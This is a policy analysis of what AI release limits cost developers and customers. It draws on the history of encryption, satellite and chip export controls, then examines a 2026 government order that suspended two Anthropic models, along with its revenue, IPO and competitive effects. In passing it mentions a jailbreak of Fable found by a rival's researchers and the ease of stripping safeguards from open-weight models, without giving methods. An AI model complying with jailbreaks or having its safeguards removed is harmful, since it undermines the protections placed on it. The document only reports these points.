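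The controls also affected American users, although no law limited what they could buy. Netscape put a version of its browser with weak encryption on the internet, because foreigners could download it, and sold a stronger version in shops. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption worldwide, and customers who wanted something stronger had to replace it themselves. Supporting two versions of a product cost more than writing them, so many companies made only the weak one. The FBI told the council that export controls might well have slowed sales of encryption inside the United States.

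Companies complained most about uncertainty. Officials could refuse a licence for classified reasons, and applicants could not appeal to an independent body. One company removed all the encryption from a product, including functions that the rules allowed. Another was still waiting after more than a year for a licence that its government contacts had called a formality. The NSA said it usually decided within a few weeks, but it counted from the formal application, while companies included the months of talks beforehand. AI developers today face a similar ambiguity about when the 30-day federal review period begins.

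#### How industry counted its losses

The council collected several industry estimates of the damage. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, added another in 1998. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, described it as the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. The upper figure comes from McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*.

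| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association, for 1993 | $160 million | Losses that companies knew about |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" because companies could not sell strong encryption worldwide |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3–6 billion, plus $30–60 billion | Possible lost sales in 2000 of encryption products, plus the computer systems sold with them |
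| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35–96 billion over five years | Direct losses, plus indirect ones such as companies avoiding cheaper networks they thought insecure |

These figures measure different things. People buy a word processor with built-in encryption mainly to write documents, so an analyst can count either the small value of the encryption or the price of the whole program. A company may also never learn that a foreign customer chose not to ask it for a bid. The council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, and it warned against basing policy on any single estimate.

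Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the loss to the country, because the engineers and capital behind a lost export can still produce something else, though less profitably. *Export Controls* (Elwell 2000), an analysis for Congress that makes this point, uses studies of other trade barriers to estimate the national loss at 5% to 35% of the lost exports. For all US controls on civilian goods with military uses, that came to between $500 million and $14 billion in 1995, or at most 0.2% of GDP. Elwell left out any slowdown in innovation because he thought the evidence for it too uncertain. This omission is serious for a fast-moving industry, where slower innovation could cost far more over time than the lost sales.

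Licensing records suggest that encryption export controls had done little harm by the end of the 1990s. In the 1999 fiscal year, officials approved 1,517 encryption licences worth about $3.7 billion and refused 20 worth about $13 million, according to the *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS. But these figures leave out companies that never applied or that weakened their products first.

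#### Foreign competitors and the end of the limit

Meanwhile, foreign companies were entering the market. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used encryption much stronger than DES. A coalition called Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the work. The researchers counted products rather than sales, and because they found most of the new products through web searches, some of the growth may only mean that more companies had websites.

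One example of lost business, described in a report by a presidential advisory group, involves the German company Brokat. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in the Netscape and Microsoft browsers, and it won half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of Brokat's revenue, so American companies had lost sales of a whole product because of a limit on one component.

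The government also used the controls to change how products worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how, until 1998, the Clinton administration made exports easier for companies that added "key recovery", a spare key that police could obtain. The advisory group reported that foreign governments and rival sellers then told customers that all American encryption had a back door. The claim was untrue of most products, but it gave buyers a reason to distrust American encryption.

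Officials relaxed the encryption export rules in stages. At the end of 1998, they let companies export 56-bit products to almost any customer. On 14 January 2000, while a court challenge was still pending, they let companies export stronger products after a technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that companies also had to report their exports afterwards, and that officials could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

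Hoffman's survey found encryption products from 35 countries. Even if many of them were poor, that makes it hard to accept the bureau's claim, shortly before the change, that the controls could be "very effective" because only a few countries could make advanced encryption. The controls probably helped the intelligence agencies for some years, mainly against people who used whatever came with their computer, but a determined target had other options by 1999. The lasting damage to industry also looks limited, since American companies still led the world software market when the controls ended.

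### Commercial satellites after 1999

In March 1999, at Congress's direction, commercial communications satellites moved from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list. Members of Congress feared that American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. Under the arms-trade rules, known as ITAR, a manufacturer needed a licence even to discuss technical details with a customer in an allied country.

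The American share of the world satellite market fell in the following years. The Aerospace Industries Association, whose members build satellites, blamed the controls. It estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009, and about 9,000 jobs a year, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. SpaceNews reports that more than 70% of the companies that answered the association's survey had lost sales. The survey figure does not show how much each company lost, and companies with a grievance had more reason to reply. If Elwell's range holds for satellites, a $21 billion loss to manufacturers would cost the whole economy roughly $1 billion to $7 billion.

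Government surveys are a better source, although they too depend on what companies say. The Air Force and the Commerce Department worked together on the first large one, published as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used a government survey of more than 200 companies, almost certainly the same one. According to the industry association's summary in *Report released on harmful ITAR effects to US space industry*, the think tank concluded that the controls had especially hurt smaller suppliers. These companies make parts for the big manufacturers and need export sales to help cover their research costs.

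BIS began another survey in June 2012 with the Air Force, NASA and the agency that runs American spy satellites. Nelson (2014), in *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive"*, explains that the Defense Production Act let officials require companies to answer. Requiring answers avoids the bias that arises when companies choose whether to reply, but a company still has to guess what a customer would have bought under different rules.

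It is also hard to say how much of the fall in market share came from the controls. Demand for communications satellites slumped after the telecoms boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers were becoming stronger anyway. The market is so small that a few large orders can shift shares considerably. Simply comparing the years before and after 1999 would attribute all these changes to the controls. Still, a European manufacturer advertised satellites without American parts as "ITAR-free", which suggests that customers minded the rules.

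The controls kept American-built satellites off Chinese rockets. Nobody has shown how much that slowed China's missile or space programmes, and China's launch industry regained some of the business by launching the European satellites. Doubts about the controls also spread within the government. The Space Foundation (2019), an industry body, cites a 2008 report that the deputy defense secretary was urging looser controls, though the foundation accepts that some space technology needs protection. In 2014 officials returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on exports to China. They had evidently decided that applying arms-trade rules to sales to allies went further than security required.

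### Chip controls and blacklisted Chinese customers

The evidence on recent controls is much better because economists can compare affected companies with similar unaffected ones. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at what happened to American suppliers when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. The best-known list is the Entity List, which includes the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

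The economists matched the lists with data on which companies sell to which. They compared each affected supplier with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers. The comparison covers the three years before and after the listing. For share prices, they examined 250 cases involving 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

| What they measured | Change for the affected suppliers |
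|---|---|
| Share price over 20 days | 2.5% lower than market movements would predict |
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Operating profit | Lower by a quarter of its average level |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Bank lending | Smaller term loans, higher interest margins and shorter maturities |

The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion for all 156 together. This total measures a fall in investors' valuations, so it isn't comparable with the lost sales in the satellite and encryption estimates. It also includes losses from restrictions other than the chip rules, since the blacklisted customers came from several industries. The data end in 2022 or 2023, too early to show much of the effect of the broad restrictions on chip sales to China that began in October 2022.

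Suppliers cut back further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not blacklisted, and began 60% to 68% fewer relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that those customers would resell the goods to a blacklisted company or be blacklisted themselves. Three years later, the suppliers had not made up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

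Capital spending held up, which suggests that the suppliers did not abandon their long-term plans. But capital spending covers buildings and equipment, not research and development, so it cannot show whether the controls slowed innovation.

*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper by the same group (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli), suggests that the effects spread to investors. It found that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that their managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China. Restricting sales to a few customers can therefore make investors wary of suppliers that have not lost any customers.

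The lists achieved officials' narrow security aim, because American suppliers stopped selling to the blacklisted companies. But those companies found new suppliers in China, and their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Foreign firms that already sold to the blacklisted companies also earned more, especially firms in countries allied with the United States. Chinese chipmakers, for example, bought machines from the Dutch company ASML for several years before the Dutch government restricted the sales.

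A count of suppliers does not show whether a new supplier is worse or more expensive than the old one. The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies down. The economists also cite theoretical work in which restrictions on chips leave the United States better off despite the cost to its own companies. Their results are strong evidence about that cost, but they do not show whether the controls were worth it.

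### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Of the three cases, encryption is the most similar to limits on AI models, mainly because its controls also affected American users. Netscape's American customers got weaker security, and Anthropic's American customers lost access to Fable 5, because neither company could separate them from foreign users. Both rules were aimed at foreigners but made it harder for Americans to protect their own systems. The satellite and chip estimates cover only losses to manufacturers and suppliers, so they leave out harm to users, which could be large for AI.

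AI products change much faster than earlier export controls did. The munitions rules for satellites lasted about 15 years, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 in five months. Annual losses from a long-lasting export control are therefore a poor guide to the effects of an 18-day shutdown. However, a short delay can matter if it comes at the wrong moment. The National Research Council observed that in some software markets the first reasonable product keeps its customers because replacing it is expensive. A delayed AI model would lose customers this way only if those who chose a rival found it hard to switch later.

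A developer can also withdraw access to a model on its servers, which nobody could do with encryption software that a foreigner had already downloaded. This makes a limit on AI more useful for security, since it can still work after the launch, but it also gives foreign customers a new worry. A bank that bought an American encryption program in 1996 could keep using it whatever Washington decided, while Legion LegalTech's developers in Canada lost Fable 5 overnight. Nervous foreign customers might drop American AI suppliers as a precaution, much as American chip suppliers dropped Chinese customers, but none of the three cases shows how many would. Open-weight models are closer to encryption software because a developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

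Foreign substitutes appeared in all three cases, but at different speeds. A rival satellite takes years to design and build. Foreign encryption was easy to find by the mid-1990s, but it was often inconvenient and sometimes badly made. AI users abroad can already download Chinese models that trail the best American ones by months, so they could switch sooner than satellite buyers did.

Limits on frontier models may also burden different companies than earlier controls did. Small encryption firms struggled most with licensing because they had no export lawyers, and small satellite suppliers depended most on foreign sales. Only a few large companies build frontier models, and they can afford lawyers and withstand some delay. The small firms at risk are mostly their customers, which build products on models they do not control and may never speak to the officials who restrict those models.

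## What do release limits do to revenue and investment?

When the government delays or withdraws a model, the developer can lose revenue and face higher costs, and investors may become more cautious about the whole company. A limit can also reassure investors if it prevents accidents or replaces sudden decisions with clear rules. The possible effects are:

- Customers wait for the model, so the developer earns the revenue later.
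- Customers buy from a rival, so the developer loses the revenue for good.
- The developer pays for compliance, such as lawyers, identity checks and staff who work with government testers.
- Investors demand a higher return because they cannot predict when the government will act, which makes it more expensive to raise money.
- Investors accept a lower return because they expect fewer accidents, or because they know in advance what a developer has to do.

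### What a 30-day delay costs

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $20 billion a year at a steady rate. A 30-day delay in release delays about $1.6 billion of revenue ($20 billion × 30/365). The share it loses depends on what its customers do and when its next model comes out. The table compares four illustrative cases.

| What happens | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|
| All sales move 30 days later, and the model stays on sale 30 days longer | about $0.16 billion in interest, at 10% a year |
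| The next model arrives on its original date, and customers spend 60% of the money on the developer's older model | $0.66 billion |
| The next model arrives on its original date, and customers spend nothing in the meantime | $1.64 billion |
| As in the previous case, and a rival keeps 5% of the sales for the rest of the year | $2.56 billion |

The cheapest case is often unrealistic because new models replace old ones quickly. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5 after five months. The second case is probably closest to an ordinary delay, since customers can usually keep using the developer's previous model.

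These figures measure sales, not profits. A developer that sells less needs less computing power, but it may not save much if it has already committed to paying for that power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

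A delay can also shorten a developer's lead. Epoch AI found that models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its Capabilities Index. If rivals keep to their own launch dates, a 30-day delay uses up about 60% of such a lead, leaving 19 days. But the index measures test scores, and many customers choose a model for its price or because they have already built software around it. Losing that time at the top may therefore reduce expected sales by much less than 60%.

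The cost is lower if the government's review runs alongside the developer's own tests. If both start together and the tests take 21 days, a 30-day review delays release by only nine days, which costs about $0.5 billion in the example. If the tests take a month, the review causes no delay.

A delay also does less commercial damage if it applies to all rivals. Each model then arrives 30 days late, so the leader still leads for seven weeks, though foreign developers outside the rule would gain a month. According to thezvi, Anthropic's listing documents make any broad slowdown conditional on the whole industry joining. The company nevertheless announced its own delay in November, so it evidently considered some commercial loss acceptable.

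### Compliance and unpredictable rules

Compliance would be difficult if the government again barred foreigners from using a model. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* explains that the internet address attached to a request suggests the user's location but doesn't identify the user. In a company with 40,000 staff, checking who signed the contract doesn't show who is using the model. Customers also used Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies would need to check users too. Weiss, which sells investment advice, expects the work to take several quarters.

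Anthropic seems to have started preparing for nationality checks. Mondaq (2026) reports that during the shutdown it changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company of Anthropic's size can probably afford the checks. The greater risk is that another order arrives before the checks work, which would force Anthropic to cut off Americans again.

The voluntary federal review also burdens developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the classified threshold, so they may have to plan for a review they turn out not to need. It also advises them to examine how the government will protect their trade secrets before they hand over an unreleased model.

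Unpredictable rules could cost more than any of this if they lead investors to demand a higher return. A common formula values a company by dividing next year's payout to shareholders by the difference between the return investors demand and the payout's growth rate. If next year's payout is $10 billion and grows by 5% a year, the company is worth $200 billion when investors demand a 10% return, but only $167 billion when they demand 11%. That loss of about $33 billion is roughly 20 times the sales held up by the 30-day delay.

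Nobody knows whether the June order raised the return investors demand by a full percentage point or by almost nothing. Anthropic's junior debt yields about 8.5%, according to thezvi, but that yield also compensates lenders for the risk of slower growth, stronger rivals and huge computing bills. Investors can partly protect themselves against an order aimed at one company by owning shares in its rivals, but this doesn't work if a rule restricts every developer at once. Equal treatment therefore reassures investors only if the rule is also predictable.

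FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives the clearest estimate of the order's effect in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It compared its forecasts from before the order with new ones made on 18 June, while the models were still offline. An IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares to the public.

| Forecast | Before the order | During the shutdown |
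|---|---|---|
| Chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |
| Market value 90 days after the IPO, middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after the IPO, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The middle estimate rose because SpaceX had just listed at a high price, which FutureSearch took as a good sign for other large technology companies. The low estimate, which FutureSearch gave the actual value a 90% chance of exceeding, fell by $123 billion. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch raised the low estimate to about $720 billion. It didn't reverse the whole cut because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product.

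This is one forecaster's judgement, not a price anyone paid. Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's middle estimate. The fear of a long delay may still have been reasonable in June, because a good forecast can assign some probability to a bad outcome that never happens.

Limits could also raise a company's value by preventing a disaster. Anthropic warned in its prospectus for future shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders could then lose their entire investment. But a limit on release reduces this risk only if it prevents the accident, and the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

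### Revenue and spending during 2026

Anthropic's revenue kept rising through the shutdown. Annualised revenue, also called the run rate, projects a recent period's sales over a full year.

| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May | $47 billion | the company |
| End of July | over $65 billion | one source, speaking to Reuters |
| End of September | $71 billion | the listing documents |
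| End of October | $81 billion | the listing documents |

The May figure is from Fortune (2026), and the September and October figures are from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Growth was slowest in August and September, when Fable was back on sale. If the shutdown had driven many customers away, the slowdown would probably have begun sooner. But the July figure comes from an unnamed source, so exactly when the slowdown began is uncertain.

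Quarterly results also show no obvious loss. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that before the order, Anthropic projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. It earned $11.56 billion, although the models were offline for most of the quarter's last three weeks. Operating income was $974 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), compared with the $559 million projected in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order*. But the projections may have been cautious, and Anthropic might have beaten them by more if Fable had stayed available.

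A rough calculation shows why a loss could easily go unnoticed. At an annualised $50 billion, Anthropic takes in about $2.5 billion in 18 days. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have brought in a fifth of that, and every customer went back to the Opus models for the same amount of work at half the price, the company would have lost about $250 million, or roughly 2% of its revenue for the quarter. That is much less than the almost $7 billion by which quarterly revenue had just grown.

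Demand was also rising fast. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, so customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Sales could have grown quickly even if the order had put off many buyers.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $16.96 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, may be nearing saturation. Thezvi lists other possible causes, including data-retention problems with Fable, disappointing Opus models, competition from OpenAI's Astra and a seasonal dip. Customers' wariness after the shutdown may also have contributed, but nobody has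 separated its effect from those of the other causes.

The study of chip controls compared affected suppliers with unaffected ones, but there is no similar developer that the government left alone to compare with Anthropic. There are only a few frontier developers, and OpenAI, the closest match, had to limit GPT-5.6 in the same weeks. Anthropic's growth therefore rules out a commercial disaster, but the limits could still have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

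Capital-spending plans are even weaker evidence. In July, within weeks of the order, Amazon raised its planned spending for 2026 to about $220 billion, according to *Fortune*, and Alphabet raised its own plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. These increases suggest that the order did not badly frighten the companies. But both build data centres for many customers and plan them years ahead, so an 18-day shutdown of two models gave them little reason to change their plans.

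### Share prices and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic was still a private company in June, so it had no public share price. Finance News Network's *US Curbs Anthropic AI, Shakes Sector* describes another strong session for American AI shares around the time of the order. The government's letter arrived after the New York markets had closed for the weekend, so that day's prices could not reflect it.

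The largest share-price move was in Hong Kong, where Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.ai's GLM models, rose by as much as 48% on Monday, 15 June. NDTV's *This AI Firm’s Stock Jumped 33% After US Government Restricts Access* reports that the gain later narrowed to 33%. One investment strategist said investors were rewarding Zhipu for opening up its newest model while Anthropic had to restrict foreign users.

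Two other pieces of news that day could explain much of the rise. JPMorgan raised its target price for Zhipu from HK$950 to HK$1,400, and Zhipu said it would release GLM-5.2 as open source. The Straits Times' *Zhipu shares soar 48% after JPMorgan picks Chinese firm as AI winner* reports that shares in MiniMax, Zhipu's Chinese rival, fell by up to 4.8% after JPMorgan lowered its rating. If the American order had been the main cause of Zhipu's rise, MiniMax should have benefited too. The order may have added to Zhipu's gain, but it is impossible to tell from the price movement by how much.

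The order also put pressure on Anthropic to settle. Anthropic had confidentially filed for an IPO at the start of June, and Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out that selling shares would be hard while a key product was off the market. A company in this position may accept government conditions it would otherwise fight, because a long court case could delay the listing.

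Anthropic named the June restrictions as a risk in its prospectus and warned that the government could take similar action again, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* (Reuters, via Mint). The company gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, so the bigger worry is losing the confidence of commercial customers and partners. The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but from the February ban on federal use and the Pentagon's designation, not from the June restrictions.

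According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter American rules could help rivals in countries with fewer rules, and that limits on deployment could shrink its market. Companies disclose many unlikely risks, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. The warnings show that Anthropic and its lawyers considered government restrictions important enough to mention, but they don't show how much money they expected the company to lose.

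The June order may have hurt investor confidence, but it did not prevent Anthropic from holding the largest IPO on record five months later. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% higher on their first day.

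Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but some had lowered their estimates to $1.1 trillion by November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The estimates fell after a company briefing on its finances and again after a sharp drop in technology shares, not after a limit on a model. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that some investors feared a regulatory crackdown by the new Democratic Congress, so the price may already include a discount for future rules.

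### What customers say they lost

Legion LegalTech made the most specific claim of harm. It said in its lawsuit that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Legion also argued that losing access was gradually eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.

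Fable had been available for only about three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Legion therefore lost a recent improvement and any work it had done to build Fable into its product, but it could still use the tools it had relied on a week earlier. The loss could matter a great deal to a small company that had promised its customers new features, though no court tested the claim.

Other customers may face costs even if they lose no sales. A careful company abroad might pay for a second supplier and test its software on both models. Multinational teams may also be unable to share a tool with foreign colleagues, according to Mondaq. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted in Roytburg's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026), expects some foreign customers to switch to models made in their own countries, though he thinks Europe has no real alternative of its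 own.

Customers might also ask for new contract terms, such as a refund if the government shuts a model down. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection. But that warning is about the dispute with the Pentagon, and it doesn't show that customers have already changed their contracts.

### Light rules or a predictable licence?

Many technology investors prefer as few rules as possible. AP reported that venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October praised the White House's hands-off approach, which they expected to raise profits at companies that build AI-powered defence and security systems. One speaker pointed to $13.5 billion in planned defence spending on autonomous systems and AI. That spending would attract investors under stricter release rules too, so their enthusiasm doesn't show how much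 the light rules are worth.

Having few rules also did not protect Anthropic in June. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, complained to Roytburg that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was judging models. Linthicum expected such sudden action to have a chilling effect and make OpenAI think twice before launching its next model.

In 2026, the people who want firmer rules have mostly been developers, researchers and safety advocates rather than investors. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the companies' voluntary promises were "no substitute for hard law". He was concerned about safety, but investors could also benefit from a licence with published criteria and a firm deadline, because they would know the longest possible delay and could include it in their forecasts.

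The disadvantage of a licence is that it would delay every model, while a sudden order might affect very few. In the $20 billion example, a guaranteed 30-day wait delays $1.6 billion. A 10% chance of an 18-day shutdown costs about $0.1 billion on average, so an investor who expects every shutdown to be that short should prefer light rules.

But nobody knew in mid-June how long the shutdown would last. FutureSearch estimated then that there was a 15% chance that no model of Fable's class would be available in May 2027, 11 months later. If that meant 11 months of lost sales, the expected loss from that risk alone would be about $2.8 billion, more than the cost of the 30-day wait. The financial case for a licence therefore depends on whether it would prevent long shutdowns. If officials could still send an export-control letter after granting one, investors would face the delay and still risk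 a long shutdown.

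## Who gains and who loses competitively?

Delaying one developer's release can shift sales to another. The likely winners from release limits are developers that can afford the compliance work, rivals that the government does not restrict, and organisations on the list for early access. Small American developers and foreign customers have more to lose. Chinese developers have gained many users in 2026, but price is a better explanation than the June order for most of that growth.

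### Large and small American developers

Some compliance costs are about the same for every company, so they burden small companies most. If preparing a model for federal review cost $5 million in lawyers, secure computers and staff time, that would be 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 5% for one with $100 million. Just Security, a law and policy website, similarly argues that the legal checks laboratories need before they cooperate on security distract small startups from their main work.

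Large companies also learned the rules of the review first. On 4 August, White House staff took invited companies through the unpublished framework. Accounts of the guest list differ. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Fortune (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Semafor reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the talks. These accounts could all be true if officials invited a few small companies and left out most of the others. Semafor also reports that some people in the industry worry that companies without a briefing will not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

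On 9 September, more than 25 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which regulated companies turn the rules to their own advantage.

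A common argument is that a capability threshold spares small firms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, so many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. They could launch immediately, while Anthropic waited up to 30 days. The framework also limits how a developer's own employees can use the model during the review, a restriction that smaller companies would avoid.

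This reply is convincing for a company far behind the frontier, but less so for one that is catching up. According to Axios' sources, the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", so a growing company cannot tell when the framework will start to apply to it. Its first review would come just as it had a model good enough to take customers from the leaders, who would already know the process well. This is still a prediction, and the coalition's letter names no small developer that has delayed or dropped a model because of the framework.

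### When an order names one company

The June order covered two Anthropic models and left other American models on sale. Customers could switch to a rival the same evening. The 18-day interruption was also more than a third of the seven weeks that a top model typically keeps its lead.

Some evidence suggests that this hurt Anthropic. A press report copied in Link mailing list's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* attributes a June dip in the company's revenue growth to the order, and says growth then rebounded. It also says that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% during the following quarter, after the launch of GPT-5.6. But Fable was back on sale by then, and GPT-5.6 is much cheaper, so price may explain OpenAI's gain. OpenAI's ability to benefit from the shutdown was also limited because it could not launch GPT-5.6 widely until afterwards.

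Fable was also a fairly small part of Anthropic's business. A month after its launch, it accounted for 11% of customers' spending on Anthropic and 6% of their tokens, the fragments of text used to measure and bill for use, according to data from the business-payments company Ramp cited by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. The shutdown took up much of that month and probably lowered both shares, but most of Anthropic's revenue still came from models that the order did not affect.

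An order against one company also gives its competitors a reason to report flaws in its models. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* points out that Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable jailbreak, sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and the order affected none of them. But Amazon has also invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and provides much of its computing power, so it also stood to lose from a shutdown. These mixed interests are a good reason for officials to have someone independent repeat a competitor's test before acting on it, though they do not show that Amazon acted in bad faith.

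### Partners with early access

Early access gives an organisation a head start on fixing its own security flaws. If it sells security services, it can also offer customers a better search for flaws than its competitors can. For example, only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April analysis in ProMarket, an antitrust publication, which argued that this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade.

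Some of the benefit reaches outsiders, such as Firefox users. A security consultancy that is not on the partner list gets no offsetting benefit, and may lose a contract because it cannot run the same tests as a partner. Since officials now help choose the partners, customers might also take the consultancy's absence as a bad sign, even if nobody ever considered it for the list. The published results from Glasswing cover flaws and patches, so they do not show how much business the partners have won.

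### American open-weight developers

Users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the weights after a mistaken approval, so a careful reviewer would need to test the model without its safeguards. This puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage. They could fail a test that a closed rival passes with an equally capable model, because the rival can keep its filters in place.

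Supporters of open weights concede in a letter published by Microsoft (2026) that modified copies are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they argue against a ban because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led the letter, and the number of companies behind it grew from 25 to more than 270 in two weeks. Many of them have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and startups want something cheaper than the leading closed models.

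Closed developers have the opposite interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies wanted closer scrutiny of open models, and that David Sacks and others saw a risk of regulatory capture. OpenAI nevertheless signed the letter a few days later. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Open-weight developers would find the same test harder to pass if it considered how easily users can remove safeguards.

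Axios reports that the federal review framework currently excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Nolan describes two views of this exclusion. One is that developers trying to catch up face fewer hurdles, and the other is that customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. A bank or a federal agency might care a great deal about such approval, but a startup looking for a cheap model probably would not.

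### Chinese open-weight models

Most figures on the use of Chinese models come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to models from many companies. The table includes OpenRouter data from the Manhattan Institute, The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026), Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. It also includes the Manhattan Institute's download figures for Hugging Face.

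| Period | What the figure measures | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads from Hugging Face | 41% (American: 36.5%) |
| April 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter | over 45% |
| 5–11 October | Requests on OpenRouter | 48% (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: 40.3%) |
| 16–22 November | Tokens on OpenRouter | at least 53% |
| Around the end of November | Traffic on OpenRouter | about two-thirds |

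Some reports greatly exaggerate the Chinese lead. Yicai Global attributes 111 trillion of the November week's 210 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 19 trillion to American ones, which leaves about 80 trillion unexplained. The Chinese and American figures seem to cover only the nine most popular models, which would leave out most American use. The Dong-A Ilbo's shares for October are a better guide because they cover whole companies, and they show a much smaller gap.

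OpenRouter's data also leaves out sales through developers' own services and the large cloud companies, as well as models that people run on their own computers. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most businesses do.

A large share of tokens can also bring in little money. DonanımHaber reports that DeepSeek's leading model processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week. Customers paid an average of about $0.0094 per million input tokens, after discounts for repeated text, and $0.65 per million output tokens. If a tenth of the tokens were output, they paid about $7 million for the week. In late October, Anthropic's revenue from all its business was running at about $1.6 billion a week.

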